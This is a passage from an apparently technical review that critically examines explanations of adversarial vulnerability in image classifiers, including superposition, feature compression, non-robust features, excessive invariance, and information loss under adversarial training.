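Stevinson and colleagues also derive the best l2 attack from class s to class t, which is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s), where W_e is the encoder and w_s and w_t are the directions the network uses to score the two classes. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This match is weaker evidence than it looks that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula holds for any linear network of this form, with or without overlapping features. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also notes that the formula alone does not establish this cause.

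The formula helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together doesn't change their inner products, so it doesn't change the best attack. The researchers varied how similar the networks' arrangements were by changing which classes' inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

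### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores. The table gives percentage accuracy and the average overlap between class directions, measured by absolute cosine similarity. The attack is projected gradient descent with an l-infinity budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions | Average overlap | Clean | Attacked |
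|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

Increasing the layer from two dimensions to ten cut overlap by a factor of five, but robust accuracy changed little. Of the images that each network classified correctly when clean, about 20 per cent were still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions, and 15 per cent with ten. Reducing superposition in this layer therefore did not make the networks more robust. With ten dimensions, the average overlap is close to 0.11, the value for ten evenly spaced directions. That arrangement is harmless in the artificial task for the same reason as the three directions at 120 degrees.

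Stevinson and colleagues interpret the flat robust accuracy differently. As the layer widened, accuracy on images with ordinary damage rose from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent, in line with clean accuracy. They argue that robust accuracy would have risen too if vulnerability came simply from low capacity. That is a reasonable argument against capacity as the explanation, but it doesn't support superposition in the last layer either. Earlier layers may still store features in superposition, and the experiment did not control those.

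Their positive evidence comes from the pattern of the attacks. For each successful attack, they calculated how far the perturbation shifted the score of every class except the original and the target, and compared these shifts with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The average correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend while keeping clean accuracy above 94 per cent, so the poor accuracy of the narrowest transformers does not explain the trend.

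A high correlation is partly expected in a very narrow layer, though. With two dimensions, two numbers determine the changes in all ten class scores, so the attack can follow few other patterns. Widening the layer removes this restriction and also reduces overlap.

The researchers found similar patterns in networks without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities by accident. But this experiment measured the pattern of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show that weight decay made the networks less robust.

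### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If superposition causes vulnerability, we might expect adversarial training to reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that it did in the toy model, although removing superposition completely required attacks of 80 per cent of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis trained on equal parts clean and attacked inputs and also found fewer features per dimension. Average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the adversarially trained ones. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the training must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the features were arranged.

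In larger networks the true features are unknown, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a long list. Gorton and Lewis applied this to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet against l2 attacks of different strengths. For a given number of active directions, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. A plausible alternative is that adversarial training made the activations vary mainly along a few directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if no features had overlapped in the first place.

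Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training could raise or lower their measure of superposition. They calculate each autoencoder direction's share of the total activation, pᵢ, and define the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one direction has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure, so a layer of two neurons scores 2 in the first case and about 0.6 in the second.

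The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, against attacks of increasing strength. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60 per cent. Among single-layer networks, those with 8 units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many.

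These results contradict the simple prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but they don't rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability. F depends on how evenly a network uses its directions, not on the angles between them, so a network could gain features while arranging them to interfere less. The decrease that Gorton and Lewis inferred may fit the same pattern, since ResNet18 is a fairly small network for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

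### Other explanations and language models

Attacks can succeed without superposition. In the earlier toy problem with 100 weak features, a classifier that averages them has a single output and stores nothing in overlapping directions, yet small coordinated shifts in the features make it misclassify inputs. The cause is the data, which contain many patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse. Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability, and say their account adds to explanations based on such patterns or on the shape of decision boundaries.

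The two accounts call for different experiments, one of which has not been done. It would reduce interference throughout a realistic network while keeping its data, accuracy and training the same, and then measure robust accuracy. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control superposition in real networks. The narrow-layer experiment comes closest, but it controls only the last layer, and its result there was negative.

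There is even less evidence for language models. Superposition seems hard to avoid in them: Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words) from a representation with 4,096 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their mechanism also operates at this scale but have not tested it. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) manipulates features that interfere with a target feature but are unrelated to it in meaning, and measures the effect on the target. Such an effect would show that interference matters inside a language model, but not how much of the model's vulnerability to small input changes comes from superposition.

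## Classifiers that use only part of the available evidence

Superposition concerns how a network stores features, but a classifier can also be fragile because it leaves some of the evidence unused. In the earlier example with 100 pixels, all 0 in one class and all 1 in the other, the l2 change needed to fool a classifier that reads one pixel is only a tenth of that needed to fool one that sums all the pixels. A group at the University of Iowa calls relying on partial evidence "feature compression" and argues that it is the root cause of adversarial vulnerability. Their geometric argument explains some simple classifiers well, but calling feature compression the root cause is too strong.

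### From many inputs to a few numbers

In 2019, Xie and colleagues compared a classifier to the receiver in a communication system, which gets a noisy signal and looks for the closest valid codeword. In speech recognition, each sentence has many codewords, because pitch and accent change the sound but not the text. They assumed that a classifier first reduces the N input numbers to M, with M much smaller than N, and then decides, instead of searching among the full signals. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Trust but Verify*, called this "feature compression".

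Both papers analyse a random linear projection. Projecting an N-dimensional vector onto M random dimensions leaves about √(M/N) of its length. An attacker can pass one input off as another by changing only the part of the input that affects its projection. If two images differ by 1 in each of 784 pixels, they are 28 apart, but their projections onto ten random dimensions are only about 3.2 apart. A random change lies mostly in directions that the projection discards, so it has to be about nine times as long as the attacker's to have the same effect.

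Xie and colleagues conclude that compression makes adversarial vulnerability unavoidable, but their conclusion holds only if the projection is random. Vulnerability depends on which directions the classifier keeps as well as on how many. Suppose that two classes differ in only one of the 784 pixels, and that the classifier keeps only that pixel. Despite this extreme compression, an attacker still has to move the input the full distance to the boundary.

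For nonlinear compression, they prove that the largest response to a small step is at least √(N/M) times the average response to a random small step. The one-pixel classifier in this example also satisfies this bound, yet it is as robust as any classifier could be.

In their speech experiment, Xie and colleagues tested a defence, not the hypothesis. They attacked a speech recogniser so that it transcribed ten recorded sentences as "he travels the fastest who travels alone". They then turned each transcript back into speech and compared it with the recording. The match was poor for every attacked recording, which exposed the attack, but it was also poor for some clean recordings that the recogniser had transcribed badly.

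### The direction left over after exact fitting

The first theorem in Gao and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper concerns the case mentioned earlier, with d random points in d dimensions, each in its own class. The coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference between two points has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the points are about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest data point therefore tolerates any change up to about half that distance.

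The network in the theorem must output exactly 1 for the correct class and exactly 0 for every other class at every data point. The proof treats it as linear, so the score of class j is wⱼ·x for some weight vector wⱼ. This score must be 0 at the other d − 1 points, so wⱼ must be perpendicular to all of them. Those points span d − 1 of the d dimensions, which leaves only one direction for wⱼ.

The network therefore uses only the part of each data point that lies along its leftover direction. The full data point has a length of about √d, but this part is a single Gaussian number with an average size of about 0.8. An attacker can replace it with the corresponding part of a point from another class. The change used in the proof has a root-mean-square length of 2 in any dimension.

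| Dimensions d | Distance between classes | Nearest-point tolerance | Change that swaps two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 71 | 2 |

A change of half this length is enough to produce a tie between the two classes. The ratio of the network's tolerance to the nearest-point classifier's therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

### The cosine between two directions

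The same idea has a simple form for any two points in different classes. The direct route from one to the other is a straight line. The classifier's score (the output for one class minus the output for the other) changes fastest along its gradient, which may point elsewhere. Call the angle between the two directions θ. If the score is linear and its boundary passes through the midpoint, then

smallest change that flips the label = ½ × distance × |cos θ|.

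In the 100-pixel example, the line between the class centres runs equally along all 100 pixels, and the gradient of the one-pixel classifier runs along one of them. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 0.1, which matches the tenfold difference in robustness. The same relation holds for the earlier network with gains of 1.4 and 0.2. Its gradient was 74 degrees from the line between the class centres, and the cosine of 74 degrees is about 0.27, the size of the change that fooled it.

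For a nonlinear network, Gao and colleagues compare a straight path with one that follows the gradient. Along the straight path, the score changes at a rate equal to the gradient's length times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the path. An attacker who follows the gradient changes the score at a rate equal to the gradient's full length. If that length is about the same everywhere, the attacker needs to travel only the straight-line distance multiplied by the average cosine to get the same change in score. Gao and colleagues use "compression" to mean that the gradient captures only a fraction, cos θ, of the direction that best separates the classes. Small cosines are normal in high dimensions, since two random directions among 784 pixels typically have a cosine of about 1/28, or 0.04.

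### Measurements on trained networks

In the main experiment, each input is x = Az, where A is a random d × d matrix and z is a list of d bits, each 1 or −1. The last bit is the label. Each bit adds or subtracts one column of A, so changing only the label bit moves the input by twice the last column. The optimal classifier tolerates a change equal in length to that column. A linear network that ignores the other bits can use only the part of the last column that is perpendicular to all the other columns. The predicted ratio φ is the length of this part divided by the length of the whole column.

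With d = 12 there are 4,096 inputs. Gao and colleagues multiplied every column except the last by 5. This scaling doesn't change φ, but it matters for the comparison because without it, changing the label bit and another bit together could sometimes lead to a closer point of the other class. The optimal classifier would then tolerate less perturbation than they assume.

They trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden units in 50 runs, 20 of which reached perfect training accuracy. In 18 of these 20, the weights for one class lay close to the direction the theory assumes. In those 18, the measured ratio averaged 0.3645 and the predicted ratio 0.3280, with an average difference of 0.0367.

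This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers kept only the runs in which the network's gradient lay close to the assumed direction. When the gradient lies exactly along that direction, the measured cosine equals φ by algebra, so the prediction had to be nearly right in those runs. The more informative result is that 18 of the 20 accurate networks had gradients close to that direction.

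One network in a separate list of ten accurate runs was an exception. The theory predicted a ratio of 0.07, but the measured ratio was 0.78, so this network was about ten times as robust as predicted, on average over the data. A linear network can therefore reach perfect accuracy without learning the fragile solution.

Unlike linear networks, ReLU networks could have learned a nonlinear and more robust rule. But in 50 accurate ReLU networks with one hidden layer and 12 inputs, the average ratio was about 0.33 at every point tested between the two classes, much the same as in the linear networks. For networks with 17 inputs, the researchers also ran attacks. The smallest successful changes were about 15 per cent of the length of the last column, and the cosines were also about 0.15.

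For MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network and took five images of a 7. They erased part of each 7's upper stroke until the network classified the image as a 1, and used half the distance between the original and edited images as the optimal tolerance. The table gives all three quantities as positive numbers. The last two columns are fractions of the optimal tolerance.

| Image | Cosine at the original image | Predicted attack size | Measured attack size |
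|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The prediction in the third column, which also accounts for changes in the gradient's length along the path, is close for four of the five images, while the cosine alone is close only for the first. Gao and colleagues nevertheless cite the match between cosine and attack size as confirmation. On average, the attacks needed 63 per cent of the supposed optimal tolerance, which does not suggest much fragility, although they used the fast gradient sign method and a better attack might need less.

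On ImageNet, the researchers used a pretrained Inception-ResNet-v2 and paired each of four photographs of English springer spaniels with the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. Attacks that made the network classify the spaniel as a hound needed changes of only 6 to 8 per cent of half the distance between the two photographs. The predicted changes were 3 to 8 per cent. Two of the four predictions were close, but the other two were too low, by factors of 2.4 and 1.6. The attack sizes ranged only from 5.80 to 5.87, while the distances ranged from 161 to 198, so the attack settings may have determined the sizes more than the images did.

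### Whether feature compression is the root cause

The fragility in the first theorem comes from the requirement of exact outputs. Consider a linear layer with one bias per class, which gives class j the score

xⱼ·x − ½‖xⱼ‖².

This score is highest for the data point nearest to x, so the layer is the nearest-point classifier and has the full tolerance of about √(2d)/2. A linear network can therefore be optimal on this task. It only fails to output exact ones and zeros, but cross-entropy training doesn't require them, because a large gap between the scores is enough to make the loss small. Gao and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing to their trained networks, but those networks learned the task with one label bit.

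In that task, a linear classifier can get all 4,096 inputs right only if the 11 irrelevant bits never outweigh the label bit, which usually means losing most of the last column. The nearest-point classifier avoids this loss because it is nonlinear and stores every input. The comparison therefore partly measures the limits of linear classifiers. The ReLU networks are better evidence for the hypothesis because they could have avoided the loss but did not.

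The choice of optimal classifier is a bigger problem for photographs. A classifier that compares pixels has a tolerance of half the distance to the nearest hound, but pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example in which an l2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird in place. They also prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task. So nobody knows the optimal tolerance for the spaniels, and the figure of 6 to 8 per cent measures the network against an arbitrary standard.

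For a linear score with its boundary at the midpoint, the cosine is the ratio of the actual to the optimal tolerance, so a small cosine describes fragility without explaining it. An explanation would have to show why training produces a gradient poorly aligned with the direction to the other class, and the theorems do that only under their fitting conditions.

Gao and colleagues also argue that feature compression is necessary for fragility unless the gradient's size varies greatly. The earlier example with one input and thresholds at 0 and 0.99 shows why this exception matters. There is only one direction, so the cosine is 1 for both networks, but the second network still misclassifies the input 1 after a change of just over 0.01 because its boundary is in the wrong place.

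This kind of compression is measured by an angle rather than in bits. The 3,000 linear hidden units in the main experiment almost certainly allow exact recovery of the 12 inputs, so the hidden layer keeps all 12 bits of I(X;Z). The predicted label carries one bit, as does the optimal classifier's label. The fragile and robust classifiers therefore discard the same amount of information, so the results do not show that lowering I(X;Z) makes a network fragile.

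Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their theory and experiments need to cover more general data, architectures and training methods. A short version for the AAAI conference is more cautiously titled *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

### Fragile features in the data

An older explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard data sets contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Using these features improves accuracy, so a network trained only for accuracy tends to learn them.

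Their evidence comes from training on deliberately mislabelled images. For example, the researchers perturb a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat. They label the result "cat", although a person still sees a dog, and train a new network on many such images. In one version of the data set, the target labels are random, so only the non-robust features predict them. In another, the network can also learn from the visible content, but that content points to the wrong class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts that networks trained this way still generalised to the original, unperturbed data. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that really predict the class.

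Gao and colleagues object that the data cannot be the whole cause, because Li and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. They also argue that a non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one, in which case removing the fragment from the data would damage the robust feature too. In their task, the whole last column of A is a robust feature, and the network uses a fragment of it, the part perpendicular to the other columns.

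*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports a version of the second objection. It describes some non-robust features as small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with robust features, which fits the idea of a fragment. The other non-robust features it describes do not fit that idea, because they are artefacts of the data set and independent of robust features.

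The two explanations are closer than Gao and colleagues suggest. They attribute fragility to the network rather than to features in the data, but their predicted ratio φ depends only on the matrix A that generates the data. When the label column overlaps heavily with the others, little of it remains once the overlap is removed, and a linear network that ignores the other bits must be fragile. When the columns are perpendicular, φ is 1 and such a network is optimal. The network's form also matters, because a nearest-point classifier can be robust on the same data.

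Each explanation may cover only some cases. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes perturbations that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier that uses little of the evidence can also fail by not reacting to large changes in its input. If the one-pixel classifier receives an image in which the first pixel is 0 and the other 99 are 1, it puts the image in the class of all zeros, though 99 of the 100 pixels are evidence for the class of all ones. The classifier is too sensitive, because changing one pixel of an all-ones image is enough to cause this error. It is also too insensitive, because its output stays the same when 99 pixels of an all-zeros image change.

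Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) make the same point about deep networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as an input altered, by any amount, so that its correct label changes but the network's activations or decision do not.

To find such inputs, they built an invertible image classifier related to i-RevNet. It turns an image into a list with as many numbers as the image has pixel values. The first few numbers are the logits, which are the class scores before the softmax. The rest, called nuisance variables, don't affect the predicted class. Because the network is invertible, they could combine the logits from one image with the nuisance variables from another and compute the image that produces this combination.

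On MNIST and ImageNet, each resulting image looked like the one that had supplied its nuisance variables, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the other image, across all 1,000 classes for ImageNet. The network classified reasonably well, with a top-1 error of 29.5 per cent, compared with 30.4 per cent for ResNet-18 and 24.7 per cent for ResNet-50. The failure also occurs in networks that aren't invertible. The researchers used gradients to alter images until an ordinary ResNet-152 gave them nearly the same logits as unrelated images.

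A simpler task shows that the evidence the classifier ignored was still in the representation. The network had to classify inputs by which of two spheres they lay on, in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It reached 100 per cent accuracy, but in a plane through a data point and one of the constructed inputs, a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables alone, did not have this weakness in that plane. An invertible network cannot lose information, so the failure arose because the final decision used only part of the representation.

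Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. In the 100-pixel task, reading one pixel is enough for a perfect score. To move all the evidence about the label into the logits, they propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while the main network learns to make this impossible.

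They prove that this works under assumptions about how the inputs change after training, one of which is that the nuisance variables do not become more informative about the label. The result depends heavily on that assumption. In the 100-pixel task, the logits could depend on the first pixel, and each nuisance variable could be the difference between another pixel and the first. This mapping is invertible. Every difference is zero on the training data, so the nuisance variables contain no information about the label and the new loss is satisfied. The classifier still uses only one pixel and misclassifies the image with 99 ones.

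### Robustness beyond the point where the label changes

Tramèr and colleagues study the same failure when the change to the input is limited in size. Robust accuracy is defined on the assumption that no change within the limit alters the correct label. If the limit is too large, some changes do alter it, and a network that always keeps its original answer is wrong on the resulting inputs.

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label of a given input. If a network is robust only up to ε*, some larger changes that preserve the correct label may still change its prediction. If it is robust beyond ε*, its prediction must stay the same under at least one change that alters the correct label. A single limit on the size of changes could avoid both errors if the distance measure matched human judgement perfectly, but the l2 and l-infinity norms do not.

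The experiments used MNIST, the only data set on which networks were robust to large perturbations at the time. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm searched for a similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit to look more like that image without exceeding the allowed perturbation size. The researchers also made some examples by hand. They counted an example as successful when more than 70 per cent of the human labellers agreed on a label different from the original.

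| Limit on the change | Made by | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

An attack that limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change succeeded 55 per cent of the time. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

The researchers then tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87 per cent of test images under every l-infinity change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 60 per cent of the digits altered by the algorithm and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, so the network kept its answer even after the digit had become a different one. In general, the more robust networks disagreed with people more often. Even networks robust only to l-infinity changes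 below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the excessive invariance to overly robust features, which predict the label well in the data set but not in the wider task. They suggest that training on more varied images might remedy both kinds of error.

The results count against large budgets more than against robustness. A change of 0.4 per pixel is nearly half the range from black to white. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, and changes that small are much less likely to change the label. Tramèr and colleagues expect the trade-off to appear in other image tasks once networks become robust to larger changes.

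### Compressing the image before an attack

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) studies compression of the input rather than of a layer. Many systems compress photographs with JPEG before classifying them. Earlier researchers treated this as a defence because it can remove a perturbation already in the image. Evans and colleagues instead let the attacker perturb the image after compression.

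They propose that compression shrinks the region around an image in which the classifier is correct. For 100 images, they sampled a small plane of neighbouring inputs and compressed each one. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier labelled fewer of these neighbours correctly. On CIFAR-100, a single-step attack cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4 per cent, and compressing the images after the attack raised it to 45.9 per cent. When they compressed the images before the attack, accuracy was 8.5 per cent.

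The size of the effect is uncertain. Evans and colleagues state that the budgets were identical, but their default settings give the attacks on compressed images larger budgets and, for the multi-step attack, ten steps instead of five. At equal budgets on CIFAR-100, the difference was much smaller. With a budget of 0.02, accuracy under the single-step attack was 42.1 per cent without compression and 38.2 per cent with it. In the main CIFAR-100 results, accuracy under the multi-step attack was higher with JPEG compression (4.7 per cent) than without it (0.01 per cent). Compression also causes errors without any attack, so lost image quality may explain part of any drop in accuracy.

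The theoretical argument also has a gap. Evans and colleagues derive a maximum safe perturbation from limits on how sharply the compressor's and classifier's outputs can change with their inputs. These limits instead give a minimum for the largest safe perturbation, because a network whose outputs change less sharply than the limits allow can withstand larger perturbations.

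## What adversarially trained networks keep about their inputs

Most of the experiments so far test whether compressing a network changes its robustness. One can also start with a robust network and test whether it holds less information about its input. The evidence on this seems contradictory. Images are easier to reconstruct from the representations of adversarially trained networks, but according to one theoretical argument, adversarial training reduces the information that networks hold about their inputs.

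### Reconstructing images from robust representations

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on a simplified version with nine broad classes. Their adversarial training used perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 3. On the nine-class data, the robust network correctly classified 92.4 per cent of clean images and 81.9 per cent of attacked ones, while an ordinary network correctly classified 98.0 per cent of clean images and 4.7 per cent of attacked ones.

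They then used gradient descent to change a source image until its representation, the output of the layer just before the class scores, was as close as possible to that of a target image. With the ordinary network, the resulting image had nearly the same representation as the target but often still looked like the source. With the robust network, it looked like the target, even when the target came from a class that was not in the training data.

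Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the source image could change. A small change was enough to nearly match the target's representation in the ordinary network, but a close match in the robust network required a change much larger than 3. This is good evidence that adversarial training makes the representation less sensitive, not only the final prediction.

The robust representation does not necessarily keep more information, as a linear example shows. For Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the earlier layer with gains of 3 and 0.1 keeps about 11.6 bits, as does a layer with two gains of 0.55.

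Gradient descent on half the squared distance between representations multiplies the remaining error in a direction with gain g by 1 − ηg² at each step, where η is the step size. In the layer with gains of 3 and 0.1, the error in the strong direction grows if η exceeds 2/9. At η = 1/9, one step removes the error in the strong direction, but halving the error in the weak direction takes about 620 steps. If the search stops early, the weak coordinate stays close to its value in the source image. In the layer with equal gains, one step of size 3.3 removes nearly all the error in both directions. This layer is therefore easier to invert, and it also has a lower worst-case sensitivity, although it holds no more information.

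Robust features also give better reconstructions than standard ones with a trained decoder, a second network that learns to turn representations back into images. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) reports this for AlexNet, VGG-16 and a wide residual network, so slow optimisation is not the whole explanation. But a decoder's success depends on the form of the information as well as the amount.

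Spiridonov and colleagues' 2026 recoverability experiments show how much the form can matter. They used a linear decoder with an exact solution, so slow convergence did not affect the results. When they gave a random layer the singular values of a trained layer, recoverability tended to fall. When they gave it the trained layer's singular directions instead, recoverability rose in 11 of 13 models. All the networks had standard training, so the experiments do not show what adversarial training changes.

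### Effective information

Ordinary classifiers also keep far more information about an input than its label. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) point out that an image can be reconstructed from a classifier's last layer. They distinguish between the information a decoder could extract and the information the network uses, which they call effective information.

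To define it, they imagine adding Gaussian noise n to the trained weights w and recomputing the representation:

I_eff(X;Z) = I(X;Zₙ), where Zₙ = f_{w+n}(X) and n has covariance βF_w⁻¹.

Here F_w is the Fisher information about the weights, which measures how fast the predicted label probabilities change as each weight changes, and β sets the overall noise level. The less a weight affects the predictions, the more noise it gets. If some detail of the input disappears from Z under this noise, the predictions can't have depended on it much.

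For example, suppose a unit computes wx with w = 2, and let β = 0.01. If the weight's Fisher information is 1, the noise on the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs 1 and 1.1 then give activations of 2 and 2.2, about two standard deviations apart. If the Fisher information is only 0.04, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the same activations are only about 0.4 standard deviations apart, which makes them hard to distinguish.

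The noise also makes the mutual information finite, even though the real network is deterministic. For small β, and if each Z leaves little doubt about which input produced it, Achille and colleagues give the approximation

I_eff(X;Z) ≈ H(X) − (k/2) log₂(2πe) + ½ E[log₂ det F(X)],

where k is the number of input coordinates and F is the Fisher information about the input, computed with the noisy weights. This extends to many dimensions the approximation behind the lemma in *Guess First*. Only the last term depends on the network, through the determinant of F, which is the product of its eigenvalues.

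### The largest eigenvalue and the determinant

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, use this approximation to argue that adversarial training compresses. They start with the largest change that a small perturbation of length ε can make to the distribution of Z:

max KL(p(z|x+d) || p(z|x)) ≈ ½ε²λ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix at x. An attacker reaches this maximum by moving along the corresponding direction. Random noise of the same length instead gives an average of ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue, so training on random noise penalises a single sensitive direction only weakly.

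Adversarial training therefore lowers the largest eigenvalue, whereas effective information depends on the determinant. The table shows how the two can differ when there are two input coordinates. The ceiling is the highest value the information term could have for that largest eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalues of F | Determinant | Information term, bits | Ceiling, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0.01 | 0.09 | −1.74 | 3.17 |
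| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.01 | −3.32 | 0 |

(The information term can be negative because it is only one part of the total.)

Suppose that adversarial training starts from eigenvalues of 9 and 0.01 and lowers the largest to 1. If the other eigenvalue stays at 0.01, effective information falls by 1.58 bits. If it rises to 1, effective information rises by 1.74 bits, even though the worst-case response has fallen. Terzi and colleagues therefore claim too much when they treat a larger training budget as enough to lower the determinant.

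Lowering the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, λ₁, lowers the upper bound on effective information, because the determinant of a k-by-k Fisher matrix is at most λ₁ᵏ. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, dividing λ₁ by four lowers the bound by 3,072 bits. The actual information may already have been far below the bound, in which case it need not change.

Robustness limits how much information the representation can hold, but compression doesn't limit sensitivity. For example, changing the eigenvalues from (1, 1) to (9, 0.01) lowers the determinant by 91 per cent but makes the largest eigenvalue nine times as large. The inequality that Pensia and colleagues proved is one-way in much the same sense.

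Even the limited claim depends on several assumptions:

- The perturbation must be small enough for the quadratic approximation. The robust ResNet-50 networks in the paper had l2 training budgets of 1 on CIFAR and 3 on ImageNet.
- Adversarial training must make Z stable, but its loss depends only on the predictions. The output can have much less Fisher information than Z, so a stable output is compatible with a sensitive Z. Engstrom and colleagues' distance-limited experiment supplies some of the missing evidence.
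- The determinant must not be zero. ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image to 512 activations, so under the paper's formula at least 2,560 eigenvalues are zero, and so is the determinant. The approximation could make sense only if a much smaller set of coordinates described the images.

One of the paper's examples, a logistic classifier with a single weight vector w, shows how much the last assumption matters. Its Fisher matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which is proportional to the squared length of w. Making w shorter lowers the sensitivity, but if the input has more than one dimension, the determinant is zero for every w.

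### Weight noise and the Jacobian

Terzi and colleagues tested the theory indirectly by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different attack budgets. As the budget grew, the Fisher information about the weights fell, meaning that more noise could be added to the weights without affecting the predictions. They interpret this as a loss of information in the weights and, through the formulas above, a loss of effective information about the input.

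The size of that loss in bits is unclear. In a one-dimensional test, Achille and colleagues found that the upper bound on Shannon information in the weights, derived from Fisher information, was too loose by orders of magnitude.

Terzi and colleagues also take the ResNet-18 result as evidence that a network can become robust without a smaller Jacobian. If noise in the weights gives the activations a covariance C, the Fisher information about the input is roughly JᵀC⁻¹J, where J is the Jacobian. This information can fall because J shrinks or because C grows.

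But the network under attack contains no such noise. Achille and colleagues call the noise a measuring device unrelated to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, whereas Terzi and colleagues describe it as the noise that training injects. Assuming larger noise cannot by itself protect the network. In the one-weight example, raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 divides the Fisher information by 25, but an input change of 0.1 still moves the activation by 0.2.

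The conclusion about the Jacobian is still correct, for simpler reasons. A network can become more robust if the classes move further apart in representation space while its gains stay the same, or if a decision boundary moves away from the data. For example, the two thresholds at 0 and 0.99 both have a Jacobian of zero at every data point.

### How strong training affects reconstruction and transfer

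To invert a representation, Terzi and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the image until its representation matched the target. With a robust ResNet-50, this took about 8,000 iterations. Perturbing the weights once at the start and keeping that perturbation throughout reduced this to about 200 and gave better images. The target representation was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the search, not from extra information.

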